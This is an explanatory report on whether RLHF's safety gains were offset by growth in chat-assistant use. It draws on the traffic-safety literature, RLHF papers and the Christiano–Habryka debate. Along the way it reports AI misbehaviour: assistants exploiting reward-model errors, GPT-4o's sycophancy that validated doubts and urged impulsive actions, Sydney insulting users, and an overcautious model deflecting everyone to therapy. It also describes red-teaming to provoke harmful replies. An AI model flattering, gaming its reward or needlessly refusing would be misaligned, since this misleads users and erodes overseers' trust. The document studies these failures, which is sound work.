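# Risk compensation and safety techniques that also improve the product: the case of RLHF

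## What is risk compensation, and why is RLHF a hard case for it?

Risk compensation means taking more risk because something has become safer. The extra risk offsets part of the gain in safety, and sometimes all of it. Most of the research concerns road traffic, where the standard example is a driver who gets a seat belt or better brakes and then drives faster. But the idea applies to any safety measure that leaves people free to change their behavior. In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund also raised it for airbags, childproof medicine caps and hard hats.

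Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, to give answers that people prefer. It made the assistants less likely to give harmful replies and also much more useful, and their use then grew very fast. Usage figures alone cannot show whether this growth was risk compensation, like drivers speeding up once they have seat belts, or whether more people used the assistants because they were a better product.

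### Peltzman's claim about car safety rules

The economist Sam Peltzman gave the best-known statement of the theory. US regulations of 1966 required all new vehicles to have seat belts and other safety devices, and engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would be about 20 percent higher without them. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers since the rules came in. That same year he also made the stronger claim that riskier driving had offset virtually all of the devices' safety benefit, so that regulation had not reduced highway deaths.

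The reasoning is ordinary economics. Careful driving takes time and attention but lowers the chance of a bad accident. A seat belt makes such an accident less harmful, so the driver gains less from being careful. A driver who weighs that gain against the time and attention will give up a little care for a faster trip. People outside the car share the road with this faster driver but get no protection from the belt. Peltzman's figures seemed to fit this reasoning, with some occupants' lives saved but more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

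Most later studies of cars have found that drivers offset part of the safety gain. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some response by drivers, but the engineering gains appeared to be much larger. Other studies have found little or no offset. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, reported no significant support for the theory. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the same data to 2019. They found 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among vehicle occupants under the stricter belt laws and, in all but a few specifications, no rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists.

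Peltzman has not defended his 1975 estimate very hard. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called the seat-belt research "primitive" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He does defend the basic theory, and said his critics dispute the size of the response in particular cases but not the theory itself.

*User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991) opens with a claim from the late 1930s that better brakes will not make driving safer, because drivers soon learn the new stopping distance and keep the same relative margin. A decade later, R. J. Smeed replied that drivers would nearly always tend to adapt somewhat in this way, but he saw no reason for the number of accidents to stay exactly the same. He thought some safety measures would work better than others, and that those were the ones to choose.

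Risk homeostasis, the view that people always return to the level of risk they started with, is a much stronger claim than risk compensation. The study *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes the two. Risk homeostasis is a proposed psychological mechanism in which a person has a preferred level of perceived risk and acts to restore it. Risk compensation requires only that a behaviour which lowers the objective risk induces another which raises it. Riskier behaviour that follows RLHF therefore counts as risk compensation only if RLHF induced it.

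### Total harm and the offset share

Quantifying risk compensation requires both risk per use and total harm. Risk per use is the expected harm from one unit of use, such as one conversation with an assistant or one task performed by an AI agent. Total harm is risk per use multiplied by the amount of use.

A case Evans retells shows why we need to know both the risk per use and the amount of use. Over five years, a researcher named Herms counted the pedestrians hit by cars at 400 painted crosswalks and 400 unpainted ones. Cars hit 177 people at the painted crosswalks and 31 at the unpainted ones, a nearly sixfold difference. Part of the difference arose because more people used the painted crosswalks, but these were still about twice as dangerous relative to the number of people crossing. Evans suspects that the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behaviour did not justify.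 The painted crosswalks had about twice the risk per use and nearly three times the use, so a planner who looked only at the total would wrongly attribute the whole difference to the paint.

For a comparison over time, write r for risk per use and N for the amount of use, with 0 for before the safety measure and 1 for after. Total harm starts at r₀N₀. If everyone carried on as before, the measure would bring it down to r₁N₀, a fall of (r₀ − r₁)N₀. This is the fall that an engineer would expect. Use, however, grows from N₀ to N₁, and each of the extra uses carries the new, lower risk r₁, so together they add back r₁(N₁ − N₀) of harm. The offset share is the harm added back as a fraction of the expected fall:

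offset share = r₁(N₁ − N₀) / ((r₀ − r₁)N₀)

Suppose an assistant gives 10 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations, and further training by its developer cuts that to 4. Meanwhile, use rises from 1 million conversations to 2 million. The assistant gave 1,000 harmful replies before the training and would have given 400 afterwards if use had not changed, a fall of 600. Instead it gives 800, because the extra million conversations add 400 harmful replies. The added use offsets 400 of the expected fall of 600, so the offset share is 67%.

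With the same two risk figures, other amounts of growth give:

| Conversations afterwards | Harmful replies | Offset share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 400 | 0% |
| 1.5 million | 600 | 33% |
| 2 million | 800 | 67% |
| 2.5 million | 1,000 | 100% |
| 3 million | 1,200 | 133% |

The safety gain disappears once use has grown by a factor of r₀/r₁, which is 2.5 here. The more effective the safety measure, the more use must grow to cancel the gain. If the training had cut harmful replies to 1 in 10,000 conversations, use would have had to grow tenfold.

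This form of the formula counts only growth in use, but Peltzman claimed that drivers drove more dangerously, not that they drove more. To cover such cases, let r₁ be the risk per use that the measure would give if people kept their old habits, and add any harm from riskier habits to the numerator. Suppose the 2 million conversations also drift towards more sensitive subjects, so that the rate of harmful replies is 4.5 per 10,000 instead of 4. This gives 900 harmful replies and an offset share of 83%.

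Evans uses a version of the same measure for road safety, in which the actual change in safety equals (1 + f) times the change expected on engineering grounds, and f describes how users respond. In the invented example, the expected fall in harm is 60% and the actual fall is 20%, so f is −0.67, which is the offset share with its sign reversed. His review of the traffic literature found values of f across the whole range. Some were below −1, which means the safety measure left people worse off, as he judges the painted crosswalks did. Positive values are possible too. For compulsory seat belts, he put f between −0.1 and 0.2 and suggested that, if f is positive, fastening the belt may remind the driver that crashes happen.

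Evans also objected to the name "risk compensation". He argued that it gives an explanation when researchers have observed only a change in behaviour, and that science should organise its observations before explaining them. His point applies to the arithmetic above, even if we keep the name. The formula gives 67% whatever made use grow. The second million conversations might have come from people who felt safer, people who liked the answers better, an advertising campaign or a price cut. The offset share measures how much of the expected gain was lost, but no offset share, however high, can establish risk compensation, which is a claim about why the gain was lost.

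### What is different about RLHF

Once we know how much seat belts change people's driving, it is fairly easy to tell why. A belt protects the driver in a crash and does almost nothing else. It doesn't make driving more enjoyable. If drivers speed up after getting belts, and nothing else has changed, the added safety is the obvious reason.

RLHF offers no such shortcut. In outline, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one rates highly. These judgments mix safety with usefulness, since the same person will mark down both an abusive reply and one that ignores the question. Training on them can therefore lower r and also give people a separate reason to raise N. This makes RLHF a very clear case of a joint technique, meaning one that lowers risk per use and also makes the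 product more valuable to its users.

Use of the assistant in the earlier example could have doubled for either of two reasons. The developer may have kept it from the general public because 10 harmful replies in 10,000 conversations seemed too many, then opened it to everyone once the figure fell to 4. This would be risk compensation, because the added safety led the developer to accept more use. Alternatively, the developer would have opened it to everyone even at 10, but few people would have used it until the answers became good. In that case, nobody took more risk because of the added safety. Both cases end with 800 harmful replies in total, and everything else an outsider could count is also the same.

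The two explanations lead to different predictions about a further safety measure that users do not notice, which matters to anyone deciding whether to fund one. If the first is true, the developer may respond by loosening something else, which will offset part of the new gain, as happened with the earlier one. If the second is true, use will not change and the whole gain will remain.

It may be impossible, even in principle, to say what percentage of the growth was due to safety. Perhaps the developer would have released only a safer assistant, and the public would have used only a better one. In that case, removing either change would have prevented all of the second million conversations, so the growth can't be divided between the two.

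The choices are also split among more people than in driving. A driver who wears a seat belt also chooses how fast to drive. With a chat assistant, the developer decides what to release, users decide how much to use it and for what, and the harm can fall on people who do neither. The developer could respond to safety while users respond only to quality, or the reverse.

### Users, capability and autonomy

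AI use "growing" after RLHF can mean any of three things, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

In the simplest case, the number of users can grow. This raises N in the formula because more people hold more conversations, as when more cars go out on the road. It is also the change that a better product most naturally explains, since most people choose an assistant for what it does for them.

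RLHF makes a model more reliable, so a developer may feel comfortable releasing a stronger model than it otherwise would, and the stronger model could do more damage when something goes wrong. Total harm can rise even if the number of conversations stays the same. If the invented assistant stays at 1 million conversations, but the developer swaps in a stronger model whose harmful replies each do twice the damage, the 400 remaining harmful replies do as much damage as 800 of the old ones, and the offset share is again 67%. This is different from the possibility that RLHF itself helped developers build more capable systems, which would have raised capability directly, without making anyone less cautious.

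People can give the model more autonomy over time. An assistant with permission to send e-mail can do more harm by itself than one that drafts e-mail for someone to check. Developers decide which permissions to offer and users decide which to grant, and both may allow more because the system has behaved well so far. That seems closer to the case of the driver with better brakes than anything in the figures for new users. Autonomy also makes use harder to measure, because units of use are no longer equivalent. An agent task that runs for hours and accesses a company's files is hardly comparable with a single conversation, and a count that treats them alike will miss most of the added risk.

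Whether the growth after RLHF was risk compensation therefore depends on several narrower questions. What did RLHF change in the models, and how much of that was safety? How much of the growth in use did it cause, given that much else about chat assistants was also changing? If people wanted the product for its own sake, which growth, if any, should count as offsetting the safety gain? What does a model of a developer's choices predict when a single technique changes both safety and value, and have researchers studying other such techniques found ways to separate the two responses? Was concern about safety holding AI developers back to begin with, as it must have been for them to take more risk in response to safety? Some critics of alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, argue that it speeds up dangerous capabilities and cite RLHF as a leading example. Does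 the product value of RLHF support their argument?

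## What did RLHF change: safety, usefulness or both?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. This suits a game with points, but nobody can write a scoring formula for cleaning a table or being a good assistant. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned the score from people. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the clip they preferred. One neural network learned to predict these choices. Another, which controlled the robot or played the game, trained on the predictions instead of a real score.

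After 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots that had trained on the true score. Atari games were harder. The system learned some of them well, but even with 5,500 comparisons it never got past the first level of Q*bert. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which they had no formula for scoring, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time.

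"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) gave two reasons for the work. A badly chosen score can lead a system to do things its designers never wanted, which is a safety problem. Many tasks also have no usable score, which limits what anyone can build. Using human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip addressed both problems, since a robot that does what people want can also do more. RLHF was meant to improve both safety and usefulness five years before anyone sold a chat assistant trained with it.

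### The training signal, step by step

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied RLHF to GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of internet text. Such a model continues the text it is given, which is often not what the user wants. When the researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it replied with three more story assignments. The retrained model, InstructGPT, wrote the story.

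The training had three steps, and about 40 contractors supplied the human judgments. First, they wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each one gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. A second model, the reward model, learned from these comparisons to give any answer a single number as its score. Its training minimises

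loss = −average of log σ(R(x, a) − R(x, b))

where x is the prompt, a is the answer the contractor preferred, b is the answer the contractor ranked lower, and R is the score. The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) turns a difference in scores into a probability that people will prefer a. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If a scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If a scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, so training pushes hardest on pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong. Averaging over the pairs within each ranking stops a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

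In the last step, the model answers about 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to maximise

average of [R(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

Here y is the model's answer, π(y | x) is the probability the model now gives that answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability the model from the first step gave it. The constant β sets the penalty for moving away from that starting model. If an answer has become ten times as likely, the penalty is β log 10, or about 2.3β. The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text z from GPT-3's original training data, and the constant γ sets the weight of this term.

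The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people like, and a system that trains against it for long enough will find its mistakes. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this at Anthropic by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant against one of the two. At first both reward models agreed that it was improving. After about 150,000 training samples they diverged, and the one used in training gave the assistant higher scores than the other did. (Bai and colleagues set their own drift penalty so low that they thought it might be unnecessary.)

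Neither formula has a separate term for harm. A single number, R, has to cover everything people care about in an answer. R is based on comparisons that record which answer a contractor preferred, but not whether it was more helpful, more accurate or less offensive.

How much each reason counts therefore depends largely on what the raters are told to look for. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation they reversed the order, because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. So InstructGPT was trained mainly to be useful, and much of whatever safety it gained was a by-product.

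### What InstructGPT gained

RLHF made GPT-3 much more useful. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions, so a good prompt could provide some of what RLHF added. RLHF also took little computing. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training.

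InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, it invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The evidence from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is mixed. The paper's introduction reports that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, while its results section describes the improvements as small but significant, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Truthfulness matters for both safety and usefulness, because an invented fact makes a summary a worse product and can hurt someone who relies on it.

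Toxic language is a more direct test of safety, and the results there are mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic output than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful reply, but without that request the difference disappeared. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better. Human raters found the least toxicity in a model that had only the first training step, imitating demonstrations, but they also liked its output least. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias.

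None of these figures measures the risk per use. The researchers first asked contractors to mark potentially harmful answers, but stopped because this required too much guessing about how people would use the text. Contractors then recorded specific kinds of content, such as sexual or violent material and insults to protected groups, but these appeared too rarely in answers to real customers' prompts to show a significant difference between the models.

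The toxicity results also suggest that a single figure for risk per use can mislead, because the risk depends on who is using the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives 8 harmful replies per 10,000 ordinary conversations and 200 per 10,000 malicious ones. Training cuts the first figure to 2 but raises the second to 400. If 1% of conversations are malicious, the overall rate falls from about 10 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations to about 6. If the improved model attracts more malicious users and the share of malicious conversations grows to 3%, the rate rises to about 14. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse, and called the tendency to follow even harmful instructions perhaps their models' greatest limitation.

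RLHF also made InstructGPT less accurate on standard tests of reading comprehension, common-sense sentence completion and French-to-English translation. A loss of performance or an extra cost that comes with making a model safer is called a safety tax, or alignment tax. The γ term reduced all of these losses but did not remove those in reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues wanted the tax to be low because a high one would give developers an incentive to use unaligned models.

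### Separate data for helpfulness and harm

InstructGPT can't show how much of its improvement came from raters' concern for safety, because raters combined everything into a single ranking. Bai and colleagues collected judgments of helpfulness and harm separately. In one task, crowdworkers asked an assistant for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. In the other, known as red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two, which training then treated as the worse one. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm.

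The helpfulness and harmlessness judgments conflicted. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained only on the harm data did equally badly at picking the more helpful one. If someone asks for help with a bank robbery, for example, a detailed plan is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful, so ranking replies by helpfulness in such cases puts the more harmful one first.

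Training on both sets together largely fixed this, and worked better in larger models. When the researchers gave the harm data ten times its usual weight, the smallest reward model (13 million parameters) lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while the largest (52 billion) lost 1.5%. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, so they can apply a different standard to each.

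The safety tax also shrank as models grew. After RLHF, small models did worse on general tests of knowledge and language, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when the test gave no worked examples and as well as before when it did. The paper calls this an "alignment bonus". Size may not be the only reason for the difference, because nearly all the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models and may have suited them best. The gain in programming was also modest, and a good prompt improved the original model slightly more. This suggests that RLHF at least partly brought out abilities the model already had, rather than teaching it new ones.

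An earlier version of the assistant, trained with too much weight on harmlessness, told people to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Refusing or deflecting is easy to learn and scores well on harmful requests, so the model mastered that before it learned to be very useful. For harmful requests, raters in this experiment marked only the worse reply, which taught the model what to avoid but not what a good reply would look like.

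### Helpful-only models

A developer with separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness can train a model on the helpfulness data alone. Comparing this helpful-only model with the original model shows what training for usefulness does, and comparing it with the helpful-and-harmless model shows what the safety data adds.

Bai and colleagues trained some models to be only helpful and others to be both helpful and harmless. The helpful-only models were far easier to provoke into harmful replies, while the others were much less harmful and still very helpful. This suggests that the safety gain came mostly from asking people about harm, not from human feedback in general. The InstructGPT results are consistent with this, since its raters put helpfulness first during training and its toxicity fell only when the prompt asked for respectful output.

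*Constitutional AI* (2022), later work from Anthropic, starts with a model trained by RLHF on helpfulness data alone, then trains it to be harmless. In this second stage, an AI model makes the judgments, using a short list of written principles. A developer who trains in this order has a useful assistant before the safety training and a safer one after it, so the safety training is closer to fitting a seat belt in a car that people already drive.

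Part of the step from helpful-only to helpful-and-harmless also improves the product, so comparing the two still doesn't separate safety from usefulness as clearly as the seat belt does. Training against harm can make an assistant easier to sell, because few companies will put an abusive one in front of their customers. Bai and colleagues expected aligned models to be more "user-friendly and deployable" for much the same reason.

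The split between safety and usefulness also depends on the order in which they are added. A model trained only to avoid harm could refuse everything, so adding helpfulness would look like a loss of safety. A test of risk compensation also requires an estimate of how many people would have used a helpful-only model, which can't be learned from studying one in a laboratory.

### More likeable but less safe

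Usefulness and safety don't always rise together, so it matters which of them caused the growth in use. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company treated this as a safety matter and mentioned mental health and emotional over-reliance among its concerns.

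OpenAI traced part of the problem to a reward that the update had added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. The company thought that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users who tried the new version before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good.

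The drift penalty is meant to limit this kind of failure, but here the ratings themselves were at fault. People often prefer replies that agree with them, so a reward model can predict their ratings perfectly and still push the assistant in a harmful direction. Ouyang and colleagues had pointed out a related problem in 2022. A business customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

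In this episode, the product became more appealing while the risk per use also rose. More use after such an update could not be a response to greater safety, because safety had not improved. The evidence of greater appeal is limited, though, since it comes from short trials, and many users complained once the update reached everyone.

### Safer but less capable

The opposite case has become easier to find since late 2024, when developers began to sell reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with refusals. They did this with two datasets: SafeChain, in which the model reasons at length before it refuses, and DirectRefusal, which they made themselves and in which it refuses after a short, fixed thought. They then measured accuracy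 on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After it learned to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Learning to reason made the model much more capable and much more harmful. DirectRefusal then removed nearly all the harmful answers, but it left the model less accurate than before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points and removed about half of the harmful answers.

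Huang and colleagues suspect that the trade-off is unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way, but their results on two other models are mixed. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's science score by just 1 point, though it also removed fewer harmful answers. It lowered LIMO's score by 8 points and removed no harmful answers. SafeChain's creators, however, had reported gains on some reasoning tests. Huang and colleagues' recipe is too crude to settle what trade-off a careful developer would face, because it repeated 1,000 examples five times and taught models to imitate refusals without using anyone's preferences between answers.

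Reviews of this research also disagree about how general the tax is. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, and cites work by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. But the large models of Bai and colleagues improved on most tests, so the loss is not inevitable. *SAVeR²* (2026) has a better definition, because it lets researchers measure whether each method has a tax. It defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, which is zero if performance holds steady or rises.

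Researchers have also found ways to reduce this loss of capability, though a slight loss usually remains. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including using safety examples with shorter reasoning and freezing the parts of the network that matter most for reasoning. Lin and colleagues got their best results from model merging, which combines the parameters of the model before and after training.

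Risk compensation would be much easier to test with a safety technique that greatly reduced a model's capabilities than with RLHF. If a developer made its model safer but less capable, and then released it more widely or gave it more permissions, improvements to the product could not explain the decision.

### What has joined or replaced human feedback

Some newer methods still learn from human preferences but simplify the rest of the process. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes three of them. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) also uses pairs, but without the formula that turns scores into probabilities. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs no pairs, only a label that marks each answer as desirable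 or undesirable. For the purposes of this report, all three are RLHF in spirit, because the training data still shows which answers people prefer but not why.

Two other methods change where safety judgments come from and give safety its own training signal. In *Constitutional AI*, an AI model supplies the judgments about harm, and people supply only the principles and the judgments about helpfulness. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of its safety rules and has it reason about them before it answers.

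Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened even earlier in *Alignment Pretraining*, changing the text a model is trained on before it gets any feedback. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and made about 1% of the training text synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. They then gave the models a choice between two actions in thousands of invented scenarios. The extra documents reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. After the same later training, which included DPO, a model trained with the documents made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for one trained without them. Average performance across seven capability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points. Choosing between two written options is very different from doing harm in the world, but a technique like this is about as close as AI training has come to a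 seat belt, because it improves safety a lot without improving the product.

Capability training has also been moving away from human preferences. According to Huang and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model in two main stages. The first produced the model's reasoning through reinforcement learning with rewards based on fixed rules, as when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem. The second trained the model to be helpful and harmless. *SAVeR²* extends automatic checks to the safety stage to try to avoid the tax.

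RLHF in its original form used one training signal for more than one purpose, and this was most true of the first chat assistants. A newer model may be appealing mostly because of reasoning it didn't learn from human raters, and its safety may come from a separate stage of training. Anyone applying the lessons of RLHF to such a model first has to check which stage produced the improvement that people are paying for.

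## How much of the growth of chat assistants did RLHF cause?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, and it had a million users within five days. Analysts at UBS estimated that 100 million people used it in January 2023. About 13 million visited on an average day that month, more than twice as many as in December. TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram took two and a half years, according to Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events*.

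ChatGPT had gone through RLHF, but it was also new in other ways. Its base model, GPT-3.5, was stronger than the GPT-3 of 2020. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on examples of good dialogue before RLHF began. Anyone could use it for free by typing into a chat box, whereas OpenAI had designed access to its earlier models mainly for developers. Few people outside the field had tried a recent language model, so they saw several years of progress at once when they tried ChatGPT.

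The causes of the growth probably depended on one another, so RLHF has no fixed percentage share of it. For example, a chat box adds little to a model that can't hold a conversation. We can still ask how much slower the growth would have been if OpenAI had released the same base model in the same free chat box without RLHF.

### Christiano and Habryka on ChatGPT's causes

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, argued in a post in early 2023 that RLHF did not yet matter much commercially. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, disagreed in the comments, saying that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by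 raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with at least half of that effect.

Christiano replied that GPT-3.5 was significantly more capable than GPT-3 even without RLHF. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users and had made it easy to try. In his view, ChatGPT went viral because people had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected a ChatGPT trained only to imitate good dialogues to have had a very similar effect. Habryka doubted this and said it was probably the crux of their disagreement. He thought good examples would have been much harder to produce than ratings, and that imitation would have given OpenAI less control over what the model said.

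Habryka defended the $10 billion figure with a rough calculation. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, that it varied by about 50% between years, and that about half of this variation depended on which products took off. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to reach $10 billion. Another commenter thought the totals were too high and guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion between them.

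Christiano's first objection was that this way of counting would credit the causes of AI investment with far more than the total investment. GPT-3, Google's decisions and the existence of OpenAI could each be credited with many billions. He later partly withdrew the objection, because independent effects don't add up in that way. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent factors can each move it by $10 billion, because the squares of their effects add up (100 × 10² = 100²). Another commenter pointed out that if a company needed both of its founders, each can be credited with the whole company, which adds up to 200%.

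Christiano thought replaceability was the larger correction. If ChatGPT had not shown people what language models could do, something else would have, probably GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, so on this view ChatGPT brought the discovery forward by about three and a half months. Christiano wanted to know how much investment had come earlier as a result, and by how long. He made the same argument about RLHF itself, which he thought other people would certainly have developed eventually. Habryka noted that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had set up RLHF by then, and he discounted it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

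Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, he accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion, or 2% to 5% of the total, which brought their estimates closer. They still differed on how much sooner this would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Christiano guessed that the extra investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, and put the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. Habryka thought this money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment and so count for three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and arrived at 8 to 16 weeks.

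Both ranges are guesses about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole. If RLHF caused at least half of that effect, as Habryka believed, his range implies that RLHF brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought imitation would have done nearly as well, so his view implies that RLHF brought AGI forward by almost nothing. They disagreed much more about RLHF than about ChatGPT, and the disagreement about RLHF is the one that evidence from actual models could help settle.

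### The davinci models

Christiano's evidence came from models that OpenAI already offered to developers. The original davinci was GPT-3 without any training to follow instructions. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers, some of them written by people and others written by models and rated highly by people. For text-davinci-003 it added a reward model and reinforcement learning, as it had for InstructGPT. None of the comparisons between these models, ChatGPT and Microsoft's chatbot Sydney changes RLHF alone:

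| Comparison | What differs | What stays roughly the same |
|---|---|---|
| davinci and text-davinci-002 | Base model, imitation training | Access for developers |
| text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 | Reward model and reinforcement learning, perhaps training data | Base model, access for developers |
| text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT | Training for dialogue, free chat box | Base model, RLHF |
| ChatGPT and Sydney | Base model, web search, quality of imitation training, probably RLHF | Chat box |

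Christiano had seen direct comparisons of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 that suggested a real but modest improvement. A commenter who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year agreed, finding a great improvement from davinci to text-davinci-002 and a much less clear one from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. This fits Christiano's view that most of the improvement comes from imitation, but text-davinci-002 also had a stronger base model, which may explain much of its gain over davinci.

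The comparison between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 isolates the reward model and the reinforcement learning better than any other. It doesn't isolate human feedback, because text-davinci-002 was already trained to imitate answers chosen using human ratings. Some of the commenters counted this kind of imitation as reinforcement learning. The modest difference between the two models is therefore a fair estimate of what RLHF in the narrow sense added, but we can learn little from it about what ChatGPT would have been like without any human ratings. OpenAI said that it used the best data available when it trained each model, so the two may have learned from different data.

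Tests of average quality can also miss the rare failures that a company cares about most. Suppose that one assistant insults the user once in 10,000 conversations and another does so once in a million. A test with 1,000 prompts would probably find no insults from either. With 10 million conversations a day, the first would insult 1,000 people daily and the second 10. One of the commenters argued against Christiano that a small difference in accuracy on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how well two models will resist people trying to make them misbehave.

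These comparisons also don't measure growth. Developers had been able to use text-davinci-002 since at least March 2022, but it never took off as ChatGPT did. Another critic of Habryka's view concluded that the chat box had caused ChatGPT's surge. But text-davinci-003 came out only days before ChatGPT, so RLHF and the chat box reached the public at nearly the same time, and the earlier lack of interest fits either explanation. A better test would have been to offer text-davinci-002 in a free chat box. Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, came fairly close to that test. Its models, trained on role-play dialogue, impressed many people, but the commenters did not know whether it had also used RLHF.

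One user had struggled to get interesting dialogue out of text-davinci-002 and found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. Another thought text-davinci-003 was about as good as ChatGPT. If both were right, much of the improvement in conversation came between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, when RLHF was introduced. That would support Habryka's view, but two people's impressions are very weak evidence.

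### Microsoft's Sydney

Habryka's second comparison was with the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. The chatbot, codenamed Sydney internally, argued with and insulted users. Fortune (2023) reported that months earlier, a previous version had told a user in India, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method after RLHF, and that the result was "economically unviable". If so, companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell.

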